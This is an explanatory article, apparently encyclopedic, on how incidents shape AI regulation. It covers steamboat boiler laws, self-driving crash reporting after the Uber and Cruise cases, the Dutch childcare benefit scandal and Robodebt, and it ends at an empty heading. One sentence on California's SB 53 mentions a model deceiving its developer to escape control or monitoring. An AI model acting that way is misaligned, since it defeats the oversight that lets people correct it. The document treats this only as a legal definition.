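# How governments write rules after AI systems cause harm

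## How an incident leads to a rule

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that produce predictions, decisions, text, images or actions, usually after training on large amounts of data. Governments regulate them partly to prevent harm they foresee and partly in response to harm that has already occurred. Much of road safety and aviation law also came from accidents, according to Lupo (2023) in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, because new machines were complex and people often found their weak points only after a failure. In the past decade governments have written, proposed or reinterpreted rules after crashes of self-driving cars, automated systems that wrongly told people to repay welfare benefits, election phone calls that used a cloned voice, the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, sexualised images of real people from the chatbot Grok, and a 2026 break-in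 by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a self-driving car running a red light at an empty junction. Organisations differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls potential dangers "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies on press coverage, also counts near misses and unproven allegations as incidents.

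*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared three laws and found that they define narrower categories but not the general term "AI incident". The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), defines a "critical safety incident". Most of that definition requires harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, counts only if death or bodily injury follows. But the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring,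 even if no one is harmed, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopted California's wording. An earlier version used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose and a nurse catches the error. The AI Incident Database could list the case, and the OECD would call it a hazard. It is not a serious incident under the AI Act, so the Act does not require anyone to report it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses. AI has no widely used equivalent. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. If one faulty model harms thousands of people in separate deployments, that could be one incident or thousands.

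A rule that follows an incident can be preventive, imposing a duty such as testing or a risk assessment before the next harm, or it can impose liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm once it has occurred. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Kaminski explains why lawmakers in the United States and Europe have leaned towards prevention. A person harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove what caused the harm, because the system is opaque. Its programmers may not have foreseen the result, and expert evidence is expensive. A preventive rule avoids the argument over causation and can change a system's design for everybody at once. Kaminski is still wary of relying on prevention, because such rules are usually written on the assumption that the technology will be used, work poorly for harms that can't be quantified, and seldom compensate people already harmed.

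### From harm to rule

Several stages lie between a harm and a rule, and a case can stall at any of them. First, someone has to discover the harm. A car crash is obvious at once, but a person whom a program has wrongly scored as a fraud risk may not know that a program was involved. Companies' own monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Someone then has to attribute the harm to a particular system, which often requires records that only the company holds. Publicity may then bring the case to officials who have the power to act.

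The explanation for a harm largely determines what the rule will require and who must follow it. American car safety is the clearest case in Lupo. For decades officials treated crashes as failures to avoid a collision, so they improved roads, educated drivers and enforced traffic law. By 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying in crashes. Policymakers then accepted that some collisions will always happen, so they made manufacturers responsible for protecting the people inside the car, with seat belts and later airbags.

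With a diagnosis, right or wrong, officials choose an instrument:

- A new statute: the legislature creates duties or prohibitions that did not exist before.
- An agency regulation: a regulator writes detailed binding rules under powers that a statute has already given it.
- An order to one company: a regulator tells a named firm to stop, repair, recall or report something, and its competitors carry on as before.
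- A new reading of an old law: an agency or court applies an existing statute to AI without waiting for the legislature.
- A lawsuit or settlement: a victim or a public authority goes to court for compensation or a change of conduct, and the terms bind mainly the parties.
- Voluntary guidance: a government or industry body publishes recommendations that nobody has to follow.

Drafters then turn the choice into text. Their most important decision is the rule's scope, meaning which systems, companies and uses it covers. The rule may take effect months or years after it is adopted, because companies need time to comply. The next incident will show whether the rule applies to it and, if so, whether the required precaution works.

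### Focusing events and the timing of control

Some events pass through the early stages within days. In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the political scientist Thomas Birkland called these focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of worse, and affects a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and companies have no time to manage the story. The event also gives fresh proof to groups that had been asking for change without success.

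Birkland built on John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three streams that run through government more or less independently: problems people have noticed, proposals specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A window of opportunity opens when the three meet, often after a disaster or an election, and it soon closes. Advocates with a finished proposal therefore start well ahead of anyone who begins drafting after the event, and the rule that passes may address a problem someone had in mind years earlier. The theory fits a car crash better than it fits slow harm. When a welfare office sends thousands of wrong letters over several years, there is no single day when everyone hears about them.

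A focusing event brings knowledge as well as attention, but the knowledge tends to come late. David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that remain easy to correct.

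The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law, and it would exist even if governments knew everything about a technology's effects. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the term in the title of a 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. Marchant attributed the problem to statutes written as if technology stood still and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, gives the AI example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Analysts projected that the cost of that much training could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31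 million by 2029. The cost threshold would then have exempted models that the computing threshold was meant to cover.

Kaminski argues that law not only reacts to a technology but also shapes what it comes to mean in practice, through choices such as treating a harm as a risk to manage. This fairly corrects the more fatalistic versions of the pacing problem, but it does little to help when a statute contains the wrong number.

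### Steamboat boilers, 1824–1852

According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), the first federal safety regulation in the United States covered steamboat boilers and took two attempts. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. Congress considered a bill but did not pass it. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and other states copied it, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* judges these laws almost useless because each applied only to travel within one state. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The federal government then paid for research into the causes, and between 1831 and 1836 a team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments on boilers, blowing some up in a quarry. The team disproved the popular belief that water inside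 a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Its report was printed separately in 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, records that President Jackson asked Congress for a steamboat safety law in 1833 and got nothing. The Senate passed a bill early in 1838. On 25 April the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded just off Cincinnati, killing between 120 and 151 people, depending on the count. The House then acted, and the bill became law on 7 July. This is close to a textbook case of Kingdon's window, since a sudden disaster struck when a proposal was already in hand. Yet travel had been getting safer. Langlois and colleagues put explosions on the western rivers at 0.080 per million person-miles in 1825 and 0.022 in 1837. But people read about the explosions themselves, and traffic grew so fast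 that the same figures imply a rise from about 4 explosions a year to 12.

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* combined preventive rules with liability. Judges appointed inspectors, who examined boilers every six months and certified that, in their opinion, the boilers were sound. The Act did not specify how they should judge this. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay.

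The Senate Committee on Commerce reviewed the Act's results in March 1840. About 200 people had died in the previous year, more than the earlier average. Some inspectors had issued certificates on the master's word, without going aboard. The Act may even have made matters worse by requiring crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped. On most boats the engine drove the water pump, so the pump stopped too, and opening the valve drained the boiler further and left hot metal uncovered. The committee was right about this danger, but part of its explanation was a theory the Franklin Institute had already refuted, that spray burst boilers by flashing into steam in overheated vapour.

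Congress did not replace the inspection system until 1852, after seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. By then the Patent Office had reprinted 10,000 copies of long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. The table compares the old law with the amending Act of 30 August 1852.

| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
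|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspection | Inspector's opinion, no test specified | Yearly water-pressure test; for high-pressure boilers, at one and a half times working pressure |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new high-pressure boiler |
| Inspectors' pay | $5 per inspection, from the owner | Fixed yearly pay from the government |
| False certificates | No penalty | Fine of up to $500, six months' prison, or both |
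| Engineers and pilots | Owners to employ "experienced and skilful engineers" | Yearly licences, which inspectors could revoke |
| Supervision | None above the local inspector | Nine supervising inspectors with power to make rules |
| Accident reports | None | Licensed crew and mates to report serious damage that put life in danger |

The reporting duty covered near misses, since it applied to damage to the vessel whether or not anyone was hurt. The Act also required the supervising inspectors to collect expert evidence on why boilers exploded, so that the Treasury could recommend further laws. The supervising board could make rules as well as license and adjudicate, and Mashaw regards it as a major step towards modern regulation. But the Act exempted ferries, tugs and small canal steamers. Most of it took effect on 1 January 1853 in the western river and Gulf districts it listed, and on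 1 March elsewhere.

Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 Act on explosions or deaths, but the 1852 Act had a clear effect. Explosions per million person-miles fell from 0.0079 in 1852 to 0.0022 in 1853, when the earlier trend alone would have given about 0.0095. Better pumps and gauges were spreading in the same years and may explain part of the fall, but it coincided with the start of pressure testing.

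The next major test of these standards came on 27 April 1865, when the steamboat *Sultana*, grossly overloaded and with a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* estimates that more than 1,700 people died, and blames corruption and scattered local enforcement more than the standards themselves. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a central authority.

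## Self-driving car crashes and mandatory crash reports

The United States already had a federal vehicle safety regulator when self-driving cars began to hit people on its roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle standards, investigates defects and can require manufacturers to recall unsafe cars. States license drivers, and some also decide which companies may operate driverless cars. A crash in Arizona in 2018 and another in San Francisco in 2023 exposed gaps in both federal and state oversight.

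### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo sport utility vehicle, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and is separate from the regulator, spent 20 months on the case. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which at 45 mph is roughly 110 metres. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it could not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to leave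 emergencies to the human operator in the driver's seat. The operator was looking down at her phone, looked up about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. It also blamed Uber's management for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The board found that Arizona's Department of Transportation had contributed by not overseeing testing enough, and that the woman had contributed by crossing where she did.

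Uber changed its practice after the crash, for example by making Volvo's braking system available while its own system was driving. The NTSB asked federal regulators to create a mandatory review process for companies that want to test automated vehicles on public roads, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says 'Inadequate Safety Culture' Contributed to Uber Automated Test Vehicle Crash* (2019). NHTSA had by then published three versions of a policy on automated vehicles, but these were guidance and included no way to evaluate a driving system. Three years and three months after the Uber crash, NHTSA instead required companies to report crashes.

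### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021. Before then, only some companies had promptly told the agency about crashes, according to its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Existing vehicle safety law let NHTSA demand reports from any person, so it needed no new statute. But the order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and formally serves with it. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, makers of driving systems and operators of automated fleets.

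NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, places a duty on a company once it learns of a crash on a public road. A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not checked the facts. The company then determines whether the car's driver-assistance or automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash, a window that allows for handovers between car and driver. What it must do next depends on which kind of system the car has. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay attentive throughout. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, does all of the driving in at least some conditions.

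| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
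| Only lesser damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

If the company learns material new information about a five-day case, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month. A late, incomplete or false report can lead to a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

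NHTSA has amended the order three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original after about six weeks, and the agency opened its online reporting portal the day the amendment took effect. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the second amendment, in force from 15 May 2023, adopted some changes the industry had wanted and wrote down practices NHTSA already required. When the Trump administration took office in 2025, there was talk of repeal. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the third amendment, which took effect that June, as keeping the basic structure while easing the reporting duties considerably.

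Most of the narrowing came with that third amendment. Before it, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, they had to file a report every month even when they had nothing to report, and several companies sometimes had to report the same crash. NHTSA ended all three requirements, introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a towed vehicle. The definition of a crash has stayed broad since 2021, covering any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death.

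### Counts without miles

Companies reported 927 automated vehicle crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing. Since 2021, they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, including 183 with minor injuries and seven with serious ones. California accounted for 1,352 crashes, Arizona for 435 and Texas for 237.

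In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimates the paperwork the order will create. It expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated vehicles a year and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. The first figure is nearly six times the number that companies had reported in a year, though NHTSA considers the second consistent with the reports it receives.

None of these figures is a crash rate, because the order does not require companies to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Calculating a rate with mileage from another source would require data for the same companies and period. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in California, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Dividing California's 1,352 crashes by that distance gives 22 per million miles, but this is not a valid crash rate because the crashes involve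 every company since 2021, while the mileage covers only Waymo over a shorter period.

Crash reports would be uneven even with matching mileage. A robotaxi sends its data to the operator at once, but most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner mentions that the system was on. NHTSA therefore warns that a company with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, more generally, a raw count of AI incidents combines people's readiness to report, the amount of use, and the harm per use, so a rising count could come from any of the three.

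Crash counts also don't show who was at fault. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022. Careless human drivers may have caused these crashes, or the automated cars may have braked too hard. In 2023, NHTSA investigated Cruise, a robotaxi company, after complaints that its cars braked too hard and were hit from behind. The agency closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled the software.

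### The argument over the reporting burden

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from the public. The order's three-year approval dated from March 2023, so in 2026 NHTSA had to ask for a new one and take comments. Most commenters supported an extension but wanted changes. One wanted the order to stop covering Level 2 systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked for five business days to report crashes instead of five calendar days and questioned the agency's estimate of the work involved. Others wanted more data, such as miles driven, near misses and detailed road conditions, or independent checks of what companies report.

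NHTSA turned down both sides and kept the order as it was. It replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It declined to require reports of near misses because collecting them would add to the burden. It also declined to require mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies, and investigators can ask for mileage if a crash looks suspicious. Leaving out mileage is reasonable if the aim is to find defects, since one strange crash can reveal a fault however many miles the fleet has driven. The case for leaving out near misses is weaker. They can reveal the same fault before anyone gets hurt, and the 1852 steamboat law already required reports of them.

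The complaint about the burden of reporting looks weak given the agency's figures. NHTSA estimates two hours per report and a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous approval. That averages about 175 hours for each of 110 companies, although a large robotaxi fleet will need far more than a small developer. Duplication is a stronger complaint, because some states require their own reports of the same crashes. But scrapping the federal order would probably increase duplication by giving more states a reason to write their own reporting rules. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle agencies, supported the extension and called the order the only mechanism of its kind now operating.

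### Cruise and the paused video

The value of mandatory crash reports depends on how accurate and complete they are. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the part that showed the dragging.

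Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. In September 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million for this omission. In November it admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in an agreement with the Justice Department. The California Public Utilities Commission, which separately authorises paid robotaxi rides, had settled with Cruise for $112,500 earlier that year. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi service.

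The case also showed how few options the DMV had. In August 2023, days after the commission had approved round-the-clock paid service, Cruise cars froze at junctions, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV's rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit. It considered either step too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. In October it suspended Cruise's permits.

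### California's rules and the driverless traffic ticket

California has allowed companies to test automated cars with a driver since 2014 and without one since April 2018. A company needs a separate DMV permit for each kind of testing and another for commercial use. The legislature responded to San Francisco's complaints with AB 1777, a 2024 law on how driverless cars interact with emergency services. The DMV finished a wider revision of its rules on 28 April 2026.

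According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now drive 50,000 test miles with a human aboard and another 50,000 without before it can apply to deploy an ordinary car. For heavy trucks, which the state previously banned from automated driving, each stage takes 500,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the safety case must address at least 14 areas and that the DMV will judge its substance.

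The DMV can now restrict a company without shutting it down. It can cut its fleet, limit hours, exclude certain roads or weather, or require a person in the car. The DMV negotiated limits informally with Cruise, but now has the legal power to impose them. Companies with any kind of permit must report crashes in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. They must also report total miles, which should eventually make it possible to calculate crash rates within California.

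Some of the new reports cover events other than crashes. One type covers immobilisation, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The DMV had been learning of these cases from social media and the news. Another covers hard braking on faster roads and is close to a near-miss report, but it is required only for vehicles with a testing permit, not for commercial robotaxi fleets.

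On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. A California law, AB 1777, had been passed requiring a dedicated emergency line, but the requirement did not take effect until 1 July 2026. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. Local officials can also order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

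The same law also addressed whom a police officer should ticket when a car has no driver. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer since 1 July 2026. The officer records the alleged violation, the place and time, the number plate and confirmation that the automated system was driving, and leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked the violation as a clear danger to others. The DMV can then ask for video and data on speed, braking and steering.

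The notice carries no set fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that a few hundred dollars means little to a large company and that keeping count of the notices might be enough, depending on what happens next. But the count has to be complete, and after Cruise it seems unwise to rely on the companies for that. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the California State Assembly doubts whether the department could tell if a company had failed to forward one.

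In November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard", as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban came after robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In 2023 the DMV lacked measures of this sort, which apply to only one type of road. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, as Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

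The DMV's rules may not last in their present form. When the DMV adopted them, the Teamsters union threatened to sue, and state and federal politicians promised to overturn them. Covington says federal law may override some of the design requirements, such as an outside light showing that the system is driving. NHTSA wants national requirements to replace what it calls a patchwork of state laws. It plans to make its reporting order a permanent regulation, and in July 2026 the administration was working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

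### Why the response was comparatively orderly

Regulators had many of the powers they needed before the first crash. NHTSA could demand information and oversee recalls under ordinary vehicle law, which treats driving software as equipment, so it did not first have to decide whether a software error was an "AI incident". In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California, and the DMV withdrew the company's permit. NHTSA's investigation traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that had led the system to misjudge its location and shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. The resulting recall covered three vehicles, and Pony.ai had already corrected the code.

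Crashes also leave good evidence. In Tempe, investigators had the damaged car, a record of what its sensors had detected, and video of the operator's eyes. Kaminski's worry that opaque systems make causes hard to prove applies less when a system records the seconds before a crash. But companies hold most of those records, and Cruise's partial account shows how much regulators depend on companies to report honestly.

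The NTSB is independent, and Congress gave it the job of finding causes and recommending improvements, with no power to punish. It does not assign legal fault, and the parties to a lawsuit for damages cannot use its reports as evidence. Companies therefore have less reason to hide things from it, and investigators are freer to look beyond the person who made the last mistake. A trial over the Tempe crash might have concentrated on the operator's phone, but the board also examined Uber's management and Arizona's oversight. The board's mandate also includes judging how well government agencies do their safety work, which would be awkward for a regulator investigating its own field.

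The board cannot make anyone follow its advice. Seven years after the Tempe crash, companies still did not have to pass a federal safety review before testing. NHTSA encouraged them to submit safety self-assessments, which it neither approved nor commented on, and Covington observes that most contained only general descriptions. California's mandatory safety case, adopted in April 2026, is closer to what the board had asked for, but it applies only in that state.

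## Automated welfare decisions in the Netherlands and Australia

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a computer model to look for errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims, during a crackdown in which it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. From 2015 to 2019 an Australian welfare agency demanded repayment of debts that hundreds of thousands of people did not owe. In both countries the harm built up slowly, and someone who received a demand for money could not easily tell that thousands of others had received one too. Both governments received warnings years before they stopped.

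### The Dutch risk score

The Dutch government pays between a third and 96% of a family's childcare costs, depending on income. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so some families have to return money. The tax authority, which runs the scheme, focused more on fraud after a criminal group registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

The tax authority began using its "risk classification model" in 2013. The fullest technical description is in *De verwerking de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, issued in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Officials trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard, which gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. The model scored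 every new application or change between 0 and 1. Staff checked those with the highest scores by hand but could not see which indicators had produced a score. During a check, the tax authority could withhold payment and ask the parents for evidence.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score but could not produce a high score alone. The scorecards show the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it dated from 2013. Officials removed it because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had ruled it discriminatory. The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, although press reports often say that it penalised dual nationality. Officials also searched for sudden rises in claims from one nationality, and in two fraud investigations they requested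 data on every applicant of a particular nationality.

The model only chose whom to check, and the rules that applied afterwards caused most of the harm. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share could lead the agency to reclaim all the benefit a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If people it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the agency automatically treated them as grossly negligent or worse and refused to let them pay in instalments. It also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. Parents often got no answer when they asked what was wrong with their paperwork, and some lost their homes.

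### Findings, fines and disputed numbers

The data protection authority began its investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July the tax authority told investigators that it held no data on dual nationality and did not select people for checks by nationality. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that these statements were wrong or incomplete. The investigators found three unlawful practices: keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. They judged the last two discriminatory.

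In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. It added a €3.7 million fine over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, DutchNews (2022) reported. Both fines rested on general privacy law, so the practices were illegal even without an AI statute, but someone outside the agency using them had to find out about them.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. A second inquiry found in 2024 that the state had been blind to people and their rights, and blamed MPs and the press for creating hype, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent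 were on average up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022). DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest risk scores belonged to households with incomes below €20,000.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. The model probably selected only a minority of these victims. One official said staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, which would total fewer than 10,000 over the model's lifetime. However,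 the agency also said it checked nearly every application scoring above 0.8.

The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The responsible minister called the report incorrect and incomplete (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Mailing records show that the agency sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. The minister refused to reassess everyone, so the figure of 43,753 still counts people recognised as victims, and nobody can say exactly how many families the agency harmed.

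The state's liability is still growing. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, reports that a Hague court ruling published on 25 November 2026 held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The department compared people's reported fortnightly income with their yearly income in tax records. Where it lacked better evidence, it divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. As The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains,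 this works only for people whose earnings are stable all year. Many benefit recipients, especially students, have earnings that vary during the year.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then stops working and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
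|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | None claimed | A$600 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | None claimed | A$200 |

The calculation shows an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, so the student appears to owe A$5,200 but actually owes nothing. The student might have to find payslips from several years earlier to prove this.

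The government later set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, a press account of the commission's report, gives a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, puts the number at about 433,000 people, with debts of roughly A$4,000 each, and reports that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims.

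The error in Robodebt was easy to see. The scheme was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. But the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so one person's win did little to help others. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averages in November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the practice unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero.

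### Why a definition of AI would miss Robodebt

Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, although the AI Incident Database lists it. A clerk could have made the same mistake by hand, but automation let the department repeat it hundreds of thousands of times with little human checking.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs from the input it receives. Its preamble says the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Dutch model would fit the definition because it learned its scorecard from examples. Robodebt almost certainly would not, although it raised debts against far more people. An agency could leave the Act's scope by replacing a trained model with a hand-written scorecard that used the same indicators, though privacy and equality law would still apply.

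Drafters have a reason to keep the definition narrow, since a law that covered every automated calculation would include payroll software and spreadsheets. For public benefits, a better limit is the effect of the decision. A law could cover any computer program that stops a payment or creates a debt, however it works, because a false demand for A$5,200 does the recipient the same harm whether the program learned its rule from data or a civil servant wrote it.

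### Algorithm registers

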